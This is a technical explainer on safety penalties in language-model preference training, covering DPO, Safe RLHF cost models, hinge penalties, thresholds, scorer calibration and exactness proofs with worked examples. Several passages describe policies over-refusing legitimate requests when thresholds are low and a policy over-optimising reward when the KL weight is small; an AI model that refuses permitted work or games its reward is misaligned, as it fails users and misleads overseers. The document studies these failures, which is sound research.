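# Safety penalties in preference optimisation: hinge terms, unsafe-score thresholds and their calibration

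## Preference training, unsafe scores and the threshold

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely. What people prefer and what is safe can come apart, so developers sometimes add a safety penalty to the training loss. One form of penalty needs an unsafe score $u(x,y)$, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely response $y$ to prompt $x$ is to be unsafe, and a threshold $\tau$. Up to the threshold the penalty is zero, and above it the penalty rises in a straight line:

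$$\lambda \cdot \max(0,\; u(x,y) - \tau)$$

This function is called a hinge penalty because its graph looks like an open hinge. The fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the slope.

### Learning from pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred and the response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Most methods connect such choices to numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

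$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. A reward model is a neural network trained to output rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

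Predicted choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. This does no harm when ranking responses, but a safety threshold needs a zero point. That has to come from a source other than comparisons, which can show that one response is worse than another but not that either is acceptable.

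With a reward in hand, training looks for a policy $\pi$ (the model under training) that earns high reward without moving far from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big(\bar{r}(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term, $\bar{r}(\pi)$, is the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge. The KL term is included because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on training from human feedback, describes the two extremes: a large $\beta$ keeps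 the policy close to the reference model, while a small $\beta$ lets it over-optimise the reward.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 1.2 at $\beta = 1$ and about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$.

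Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the solution in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The loss for one pair is then

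$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ as before, and training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. Only the gap between the two logarithms counts, so, as Lambert points out, the loss can fall while the preferred response itself becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster.

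### When the preferred answer is the harmful one

The DPO loss has no safety term. If annotators preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one, training pushes the model to make the harmful answer relatively more likely.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two responses to the prompt "How to become a serial killer". The first declines and mentions the legal risks. The second follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. An annotator judging helpfulness should pick the second, and one judging harmlessness should pick the first. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives scores for two responses to a request for a US senator's home address. The response that supplies an address scores 10.09 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. Training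 on the helpfulness comparison alone would favour supplying the address.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) shows the effect on a trained model. Ordinary DPO raised the average helpfulness reward of a Llama-2-7B model from 1.78 to 6.16. Average cost, a learned measure of harmfulness, rose from 10.63 to 12.45, but costs varied so much between responses (a standard deviation of nearly 19) that this increase deserves little weight. The clearer result is that helpfulness rose substantially with no reduction in harm.

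How often preference and safety conflict depends on the prompts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, in 5,168 comparisons of medical answers, the preferred answer was strictly less safe in 4.0% and no safer in 46.0%. The difference of 42% consists of safety ties, many of which may be between two perfectly safe answers. Outright conflict was therefore fairly rare in that setting, but it is presumably more common with prompts that ask for something dangerous.

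The usual remedy is to ask annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The best-known public dataset built this way is *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), compiled at Peking University, with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question–answer pairs. People and AI together labelled each pair as safe or unsafe, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also contains 166,800 preference comparisons, some with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall ranking. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses the separate fields to isolate conflicts between helpfulness and safety, keeping only the rows where the two responses differ in severity and the more helpful one is not the safer one.

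Separate questions also seem easier to answer. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) reports that annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. These improvements are modest, and annotators still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons.

The safer response in a harmlessness ranking can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The figure depends on one judging model and one definition of harm, but it is not very surprising, because language models wrote most of the prompts under instructions to violate safety guidelines, and the responses came from models with no particular safety training. A DPO run that treats the chosen responses as examples of good behaviour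 would then mostly learn from bad answers that were paired with worse ones. The absolute safe/unsafe labels provide a fixed threshold for safety, which comparisons lack.

### Three kinds of scorer

Labels cover only the responses in the dataset, so training needs a scorer to penalise new ones. The three main kinds of scorer return rather different numbers.

A cost model starts from human harmlessness judgements. Dai and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter language model and replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number $C(x,y)$. If $y_1$ is the more harmful of two responses, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless, the loss for the pair is

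$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

The first term is Bradley–Terry again, applied to harm. The other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, making zero the dividing line. The terms can conflict, and critics of this design argue that the ranking term sometimes pushes safe responses above zero. The score has no upper or lower bound. Applying $\sigma$ maps it to the range 0 to 1, with the dividing line at 0.5, and gives the modelled probability that a response is more harmful than a hypothetical borderline one. This probability need not match how often responses with that score are unsafe.

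A safety classifier is trained on safe/unsafe labels instead of comparisons. The one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) returns a number between 0 and 1, where values near 0 mean safe. Many current classifiers are language models that write out a verdict, and researchers compute a graded score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) divides the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe". For a classifier with a third label, "controversial", it computes both a strict score that counts controversial as unsafe and a loose score that does not. The same classifier can therefore place the same response on either side of a threshold, depending on which score researchers use.

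The last option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a true-or-false verdict and a score from 0, "completely safe", to 1, "maximally harmful". This score measures severity, so a judge might give 0.3 to a response that is certainly but only mildly harmful. A threshold of 0.3 therefore means something different than it would for a well-calibrated classifier, where a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the response is harmful at all. Other designs drop the graded score. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the policy model judges its own responses on ten facets of safety, and each response receives one of three fixed rewards: −1.0 for unsafe, +1.25 for safe, and +2.50 for safe and friendly. These rewards give a hinge term little information, because all unsafe responses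 get the same value however much they differ.

### Errors at a threshold

A threshold flags responses whose unsafe scores are above it. Because the scores are imperfect, some safe responses are flagged (false positives) and some unsafe ones are not (false negatives). *TRACE* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of safe content classified as unsafe, and the false negative rate as the share of unsafe content classified as safe.

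Pandit and colleagues give an example of a false positive. A novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says that this takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this harmless reply a score of 0.80, above its threshold for unsafe responses. Raising the threshold above 0.80 would clear the reply, but also every harmful response that scored lower. *Iris Content Guard* shows the same trade-off in aggregate. It sets each classifier's threshold by capping the share of safe items the classifier may flag, with separate thresholds for requests and responses. Raising the cap from 5% to 10% increases the share of harmful items its own classifier catches from 78.6% to 88.6% in one group and from 93.2% to 97.5% in the other.

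The penalty misses unsafe responses scored as safe (false negatives), so training does not discourage them. It also applies to safe responses scored as unsafe (false positives), which pushes the policy towards over-refusal, where it declines legitimate requests because they look risky.

The balance between these errors also shifts as training makes unsafe responses rarer. Dai and colleagues measured a harmful response rate of 53% before their three rounds of training and 2.45% after. At the first rate, a hypothetical scorer that catches 90% of unsafe responses and flags 5% of safe ones would be wrong about one in twenty of the responses it flags. At the second rate, it would be wrong about roughly two in three. A threshold that looks sensible at the start of a run may therefore mostly penalise safe answers by the end.

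### Limiting the average

Historically, the standard way to use a cost model was a constraint. Dai and colleagues first write down the condition they would like, that every response to every prompt has a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they replace it with a condition on the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

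Both averages are taken over the policy's responses, and training still includes a KL term. The limit, written $-d$ in the paper, was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

To enforce it, they subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by an adaptive multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during the run. Writing $\lambda_k$ for its value at step $k$ and $\alpha$ for a small step size, the rule is

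$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar{C}_k - d\big)$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a running average of recent costs. With $\lambda_k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, an average cost 5 points over the limit raises the multiplier by about 5%, and an average 5 points under lowers it by about 5%. Safety gets more weight while the policy violates the limit and less once it complies.

Over three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the rounds also added fresh preference data and, from the second onwards, new prompts from people attacking the model. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 gives more direct evidence of the multiplier's effect. The very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights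 of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. But those runs subtracted the whole cost, with no threshold, so a policy could keep earning reward by making safe responses even safer, which a hinge prevents. The comparison is therefore evidence against a fixed weight on an unlimited penalty, but it doesn't show how a fixed weight on a hinge would have performed.

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. If half of a policy's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half +4, the average is −3, so the policy meets the stricter limit even though half its responses are unsafe. Something like this probably happens in practice. When Liu and colleagues adapted DPO to the constrained problem, their preferred model met a limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but the standard deviation was 16.70, so a large share of individual responses very likely had costs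 above zero.

### The penalised alternative

The alternative is to drop the constraint and add a hinge penalty to the objective, so that the policy maximises $r(x,y) - \lambda\max(0, u(x,y)-\tau)$, again with the KL term. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 2$, a response with an unsafe score of 0.2 incurs no penalty, one at 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.4 and one at 0.9 a penalty of 1.2. Because the hinge applies to each response separately, very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues instead apply it to the policy's average cost, which still allows offsetting, and prove that a large enough fixed weight keeps the average close to its limit.

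The designer of such a penalty has to choose a scorer, a threshold and a weight, and these choices interact. If the scorer returns only 0 or 1, every unsafe response incurs the same penalty, $\lambda(1-\tau)$, so the threshold and the weight act as a single constant. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty with binary safety labels. With a graded score, the threshold has a separate effect from the weight, but it enters the loss only through the difference $u - \tau$. A scorer that runs 0.1 too high therefore has the same effect on the loss as a threshold set 0.1 too low.

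## The mathematics of a hinge penalty

The hinge penalty $\lambda\max(0, u-\tau)$ has two slopes. Its derivative with respect to the unsafe score $u$ is

$$\frac{d}{du}\,\lambda\max(0,\,u-\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u<\tau \\ \lambda & \text{if } u>\tau \end{cases}$$

The penalty's graph has a corner at $\tau$, where the slope is undefined, so software uses a value between 0 and $\lambda$, usually 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, lowering a response's score from 0.4 to 0.1 leaves the penalty unchanged, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the penalty by the same amount as lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5.

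How this slope affects the policy depends on what the policy outputs. A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, so an optimiser can nudge the action itself downhill. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tried this with a hinge penalty on each action. It did produce safe actions, but it converged slowly and needed careful choices of step size and penalty weights. A language model's response is a string of discrete words, which training cannot nudge in this way. Training can only change how probable each response is. Writing $h(y)$ for the penalty on response $y$, reinforcement learning uses the identity

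$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The push against a response is therefore proportional to the size of its penalty, not to the hinge's slope. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, a response scored 0.9 gets four times the push of one scored 0.6. A response scored 0.4 gets no push, but its probability still rises when others fall because probabilities sum to one.

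### Other penalty shapes

The table compares the hinge with three alternatives at $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$. The log barrier has its own parameter $t$, set to 20.

| Penalty | Formula | $u=0.4$ | $u=0.6$ | $u=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\lambda(u-\tau)$ | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hinge | $\lambda\max(0,u-\tau)$ | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Squared hinge | $\lambda\max(0,u-\tau)^2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Log barrier | $-\tfrac{1}{t}\log(\tau-u)$ | 0.12 | infinite | infinite |

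A linear penalty becomes a bonus when the unsafe score falls below the threshold. A hinge penalty is zero there, so it gives no incentive to lower the score further, and responses may cluster just below the threshold.

The squared hinge penalty rises slowly just past the threshold. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) added one to a robot's reward, starting with a limit stricter than the real one and raising the penalty's weight during training. They warn that such a penalty enforces the limit only once training has converged, so they also restricted the robot's torque.

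Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* that the plain hinge is too weak against severe violations. Their penalty is linear near the limit and squared far from it. This argument depends on the scale of the score. At equal weights, the squared hinge is steeper than the plain one only where the excess over the threshold is above 0.5, and larger only where the excess is above 1. An unsafe score between 0 and 1 exceeds the threshold $\tau$ by at most $1-\tau$, so the squared hinge is never the larger penalty unless it has a larger weight.

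The log barrier comes from interior-point methods, a long-established way of solving constrained optimisation problems. *IPO* (2019) adds it to a reinforcement-learning objective as a smooth approximation to a penalty that is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it. A larger $t$ makes the approximation closer. The barrier slightly penalises even policies that comply, and it is undefined for those that don't, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the limit. *IPO* applies the barrier to the average cost. It can't sensibly be applied to single responses from a language model, because the model gives every possible response some probability, however small, and one response over the threshold would make the average penalty infinite.

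Two variants smooth the hinge's corner. Gao and colleagues replace $\max(0,z)$ with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$. This needs rescaling for a 0-to-1 score, because the unscaled function's slope rises only from 0.38 at 0.5 below the threshold to 0.62 at 0.5 above it, which is closer to a straight line than to a hinge. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, choose among ready-made candidate responses without any training, and in several experiments they use an S-shaped sigmoid penalty. This penalty is slightly positive just below the limit, which discourages risks right at the limit. But it also levels off so quickly that, at their setting, a risk 0.2 above the limit receives more than 99% of the maximum penalty, and higher risks are penalised almost the same.

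### Threshold and weight together

Unsafe scores are at most 1, so the hinge penalty is at most $\lambda(1-\tau)$. With $\lambda = 10$, this maximum is 8 at a threshold of $\tau = 0.2$, 5 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore removes the penalty on scores between those values and cuts the penalty on the worst possible response by four fifths.

A designer can restore the old maximum by raising the weight to 50. This makes the penalty five times as steep, so a scoring error of 0.05 above the threshold changes it by 2.5 instead of 0.5. The threshold and weight have to be chosen together, and both choices depend on the scale of the reward. If a harmful response has a reward more than $\lambda(1-\tau)$ above that of a safe one, the penalty cannot reverse their order, even at the maximum unsafe score of 1.

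### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt.

| | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reward $r$ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe score $u$ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The exact solution for reward plus a KL term carries over, with the reward reduced by the penalty:

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\left(r \,-\, \lambda\max(0,\,u-\tau)\right)/\beta}$$

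With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, only the harmful answer exceeds the threshold. It does so by 0.35, so its penalty is 3.5 and its net reward is −0.5. Multiplying each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its net reward gives 0.20 for the refusal, 3.69 for the careful answer and 0.18 for the harmful one. Dividing these by their sum gives the probabilities in the first row below.

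| Threshold | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.5$ | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| $\tau=0.2$ | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| $\tau=0.9$ | 2% | 37% | 61% |

At a threshold of 0.9, no answer is penalised, so the last row also shows what the policy would do with no penalty. At 0.2, the penalty on the careful answer is 2.5. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, the harmful share falls by about three percentage points and the refusal share rises by 34. The policy over-refuses even with no scoring error, because the threshold is below the score of a useful answer.

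The example also shows that a higher weight can offset a higher threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.7 with the same weight lets the harmful share rise to 26%. Raising the weight to 23.3 as well restores the 5/91/4 split, because the harmful answer's penalty is again 3.5. The two settings are equivalent on these three responses, but they would differ on a response scored 0.6, which has a penalty of 1 under the original setting and none under the new one.

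### One response, one prompt or the whole average

So far the hinge has applied to each response. It can also apply to an average, and the difference is large. Suppose half of a policy's responses score 0 and half score 0.9, with $\tau = 0.5$ and a weight of 1. The average score is 0.45, so a hinge on the average is zero. Applied to each response, the hinge is 0 for one half and 0.4 for the other, which averages 0.2. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds because the hinge bends upwards:

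$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,u-\tau)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[u]-\tau\big)$$

A hinge on each prompt's average falls in between. If every prompt gets equal numbers of 0s and 0.9s, its average is 0.45 and the penalty is zero. If half the prompts always get 0 and the other half always get 0.9, the penalty is 0.2, the same as for separate responses. Averaging within a prompt stops harmless answers about cooking from offsetting harmful ones about weapons, but it still lets a refusal offset a harmful answer to the same question.

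Pandit and colleagues use two of these versions. Their training objective has a hinge on the overall average, with the gradient

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\bar{r} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{\bar{c} > d\}\,\nabla_\theta\,\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{c}$ are the average reward and cost, $d$ is the limit and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the average cost exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The indicator works like a switch for the whole policy. While the average is over the limit, training pushes against every response in proportion to its cost, including responses that are individually fine. Once the average complies, even the worst response goes unpenalised. The switch is noisy too. For the half-and-half policy above, with a true average of 0.45, about one random batch of 64 responses in five would have an average over 0.5 and trigger the penalty. When Pandit and colleagues choose among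 sampled responses after training, they apply the hinge to each response instead, and justify this as the more conservative choice by Jensen's inequality.

A hinge on the average equals the largest value of $\mu(\mathbb{E}[u]-\tau)$ for any multiplier $\mu$ between 0 and $\lambda$, which is the form that Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use for a single prompt. For a given $\mu$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\mu u)/\beta}$, so each response in effect receives a linear penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same structure to reduce a safety constraint on an average to a search for one non-negative number. In the three-response example with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, $\mu$ is 3.42, and the policy refuses 13% of the time, gives the careful answer 61% of the time and gives the harmful answer 26% of the time. The average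 score is exactly 0.5, as required, but the policy gives the harmful answer about six times as often as under the per-response hinge. It also refuses more often, because the careful answer now receives a penalty of 1.54 despite being under the threshold.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" and test a remedy in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method uses the cost model to split each training batch into safe and unsafe responses. It maximises reward alone on the safe responses. On the unsafe ones it maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with the whole expression divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. In one experiment they started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with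 the average constraint did not improve safety further, while their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Peng and colleagues also compared their finished models with Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost. On a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the cost model rated 91.5% of responses safe under the per-response method and 76.7% under Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated 68.6% and 45.9% safe, respectively. Both gaps are large, but the GPT-4 ratings matter more because the cost model was used in training and GPT-4 was not. The hinge may not explain the whole difference, because the penalty weight in the per-response method never falls during training, while the multiplier in Safe RLHF does.

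Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue for averaging risk across responses. For each prompt, they choose the mixture of candidates that maximises helpfulness while keeping the mixture's average risk under a limit. On 440 unsafe instructions, this method selected a response that people had labelled safe 419 times. The best fixed cut-off, which discarded every candidate above a set score and took the most helpful one left, did so 338 times using the same safety classifier. The additional safe responses had uncertain classifier scores, between 0.1 and 0.5. This is good evidence against a hard cut-off on an uncertain score, but weaker evidence against a per-response hinge, which gives a borderline response a small penalty instead of discarding it.

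Much of this disagreement depends on what the score means. Offsetting is worst with a cost model because its score has no lower bound. If $u$ is a well-calibrated probability, no response can score below 0, and the average is the expected share of unsafe responses. Limiting that share is reasonable, but the limit has to be a safety budget, such as 0.01. A dividing line like 0.5, applied to the average, would allow half of all responses to be unsafe.

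Constraints can also apply to each prompt separately instead of to an average. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models this way and requires the probability of refusal to stay above one threshold on each unsafe prompt and below another on each safe prompt. The limit on safe prompts restricts over-refusal directly, which no penalty on the unsafe score alone can do.

### When a fixed weight is enough

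A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the best penalised policy is also the best policy that obeys the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) show in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hinge penalty on the average can be exact. They built their algorithm, P3O, for simulated robots, but the argument is general.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the objective without the penalty, $g(\pi)$ the average score minus its limit, and $\pi^*$ the best policy with $g(\pi)\le 0$. The optimal multiplier $\mu^*$ measures how fast the best achievable $J$ rises as the limit loosens. In the worked example it is 3.42, so loosening the limit from 0.50 to 0.51 gains about 0.03. If $\lambda \ge \mu^*$, then for every policy $\pi$

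$$J(\pi)-\lambda\max(0,g(\pi)) \;\le\; J(\pi)-\mu^*\max(0,g(\pi)) \;\le\; J(\pi)-\mu^* g(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*)$$

The first inequality uses $\lambda\ge\mu^*$, and the next holds because $\max(0,g)$ is never less than $g$. The last holds because $\pi^*$ maximises $J-\mu^* g$ and $\mu^* g(\pi^*)$ is zero, since either the limit binds and $g(\pi^*)=0$, or $\mu^*=0$. Since $\pi^*$ satisfies the limit, its penalty is zero and it reaches this upper bound, so no policy does better. Intuitively, the penalty for exceeding the limit is at least as large as the resulting gain in $J$.

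If $\lambda$ equals $\mu^*$ exactly, a policy that breaks the limit may tie with $\pi^*$. Gao and colleagues rule this out by stating the condition as a strict inequality. A more serious gap is that the last step of the proof requires $\pi^*$ to be the global maximum of $J-\mu^* g$. This holds when training can choose any probability distribution over responses, because the reward and the score are then linear in the probabilities and the KL term is convex. It may not hold when training adjusts a neural network's parameters, because the problem is not convex in those parameters.

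The next table applies each penalty to the average score in the worked example, with a limit of 0.5.

| Penalty on the average | Refusal | Harmful answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 61% | 0.68 |
| Hinge, $\lambda=2$ | 7% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Hinge, $\lambda=10$ | 13% | 26% | 0.50 |
| Squared hinge, $\lambda=10$ | 6% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Log barrier, $t=20$ | 14% | 24% | 0.49 |
| Linear, $\lambda=10$ | 74% | 1% | 0.16 |

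A hinge weight below 3.42, such as 2, leaves the average too high, and any weight above 3.42 gives the same policy as a weight of 10. The squared hinge has zero slope at the limit, so a small violation always gains more than the penalty takes away. Getting the average down to 0.501 would take a weight of about 1,700. The log barrier keeps the average slightly below the limit. The linear penalty keeps pushing the average down past the limit, and the resulting policy refuses most of the time.

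A penalty whose slope vanishes at the limit can still be useful alongside another mechanism. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a squared hinge to an adaptive multiplier. The multiplier enforces the limit in the long run, and the squared hinge speeds up recovery from violations. Adding the hinge doesn't change the solution, because the hinge and its slope are both zero at the limit.

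Zhang and colleagues show that a very large weight can backfire, even though the penalty is exact. Training estimates the penalty from the behaviour of an earlier version of the policy, and the worst-case error from this mismatch grows in proportion to the weight. Their results were stable over a wide range of weights once they had put their estimates of reward and cost on a common scale. Belouadah and colleagues, by contrast, say that penalty methods need careful tuning and often large weights. These views are compatible, since a weight only carries over between tasks if the rewards and costs have similar scales.

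When the objective includes a KL term, no finite weight makes a per-response hinge exactly equivalent to a strict limit. The penalty lowers the harmful answer's probability but never to zero. In the example, a weight of 10 leaves it at 4% and a weight of 21 at about 0.1%. Peng and colleagues prove that their per-response hinge matches a strict limit on every response, but only if the weight can grow indefinitely. Their algorithm raises the weight after each violation up to a fixed ceiling, so in practice it approximates the strict limit.

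### A bound that needs no multiplier

$\mu^*$ is unknown before training, but Pandit and colleagues give a guarantee that doesn't depend on it. They prove that if every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the best policy under a hinge on the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\delta$ whenever $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\delta$. This policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit.

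The best policy that stays within the limit incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximises reward minus penalty must have at least as high a reward, even after its own penalty is subtracted. Any extra reward comes from exceeding the limit, so it is a limited benefit.

The proof of the safety claim is by contradiction. Suppose the policy with the highest penalised reward exceeds the limit by more than $\delta$. Its penalised reward is then below $R_{\max} - \lambda\delta$, which is at most zero. The proof assumes that the policy within the limit has a penalised reward of at least zero, which would be higher and so gives the contradiction. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy's reward is non-negative. Rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, so it could be as low as $-R_{\max}$.

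A small example shows that this matters. Let a safe response have reward −1 and cost 0, and a harmful one reward 1 and cost 1, with a limit of 0.2 on the average cost. At $\lambda = 1.6$, the violation should be at most $1/1.6 = 0.625$ according to the theorem. The best policy within the limit gives the harmful response 20% of the time and has a reward of −0.6. Always giving the harmful response has a higher penalised reward, $1 - 1.6\times 0.8 = -0.28$, but its violation is 0.8, which exceeds the theorem's bound.

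The repair is easy. The winner's penalised reward has to fall below $-R_{\max}$ instead of zero, which requires

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{\delta}$$

The original constant is correct if all rewards are non-negative and $R_{\max}$ is the largest. The theorem also leaves out the KL term in the training objective. Including it raises the numerator by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the obedient policy and the reference model, an increase that could be large if the reference model rarely gives safe responses.

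The bound is safe but very loose. In the worked example, where rewards run from 0 to 3, using the bound to guarantee a violation under 0.01 would take a weight of about 300, although any weight of 3.42 or more removes the violation entirely. Pandit and colleagues use moderate weights, and their ablation includes a fixed weight of 30. If rewards ranged from −5 to 5, the corrected bound at that weight would allow a violation of 0.33 on a 0-to-1 score, which is hardly a safety guarantee. The actual violation could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

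### Guarantees about scores and guarantees about harm

Both theorems describe the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach. They also limit the estimated score, not the harm itself. In the worked example, suppose the scorer gives the harmful answer 0.45 instead of 0.85. At $\tau = 0.5$ nothing is over the threshold, so the penalty is zero and every guarantee still holds, even though the shares are 2% refusal, 37% careful and 61% harmful.

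Wrongly flagging good answers can make a model less safe as well as less helpful. If the scorer gives the careful answer an unsafe score of 0.75 and scores the other two correctly, the shares become 29% refusal, 44% careful and 27% harmful. The harmful answer's share rises from 4% to 27% even though its score and penalty are unchanged, because the penalty only makes a response less attractive relative to the alternatives, and the best alternative now has a larger penalty.

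If the largest possible scoring error is known, a stricter limit can compensate for it. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that lowering their limit by twice this error keeps the true risk within the original limit. The factor of two arises because they measure risk relative to a fallback refusal, whose score may also be wrong. With a plain unsafe score, lowering the limit by the error once is enough. But the error bound has to hold for every response the policy might give, and a large bound makes the limit nearly useless. Allowing for the error of 0.40 on the harmful answer would lower the limit to 0.1. The careful and harmful answers, both scored 0.45, would then receive the same penalty of 3.5, leaving the harmful answer at 37% and the careful one at 23%.

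## Putting the penalty into a pairwise preference loss

The obvious way to make DPO safer is to score both responses in every pair and add their hinge penalties to the loss. This has no effect at all. Write $h = \max(0, u-\tau)$ for the amount by which a response's unsafe score exceeds the threshold, so that its penalty is $\lambda h$. The loss for a pair would be

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,(h_w + h_l)$$

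Both responses are stored text, so their unsafe scores depend on that text and the prompt, not on the policy's parameters $\theta$. The added term is therefore constant in $\theta$, and its gradient is zero. A run with $\lambda = 1000$ would produce the same model as a run with $\lambda = 0$ and would only report a higher loss.

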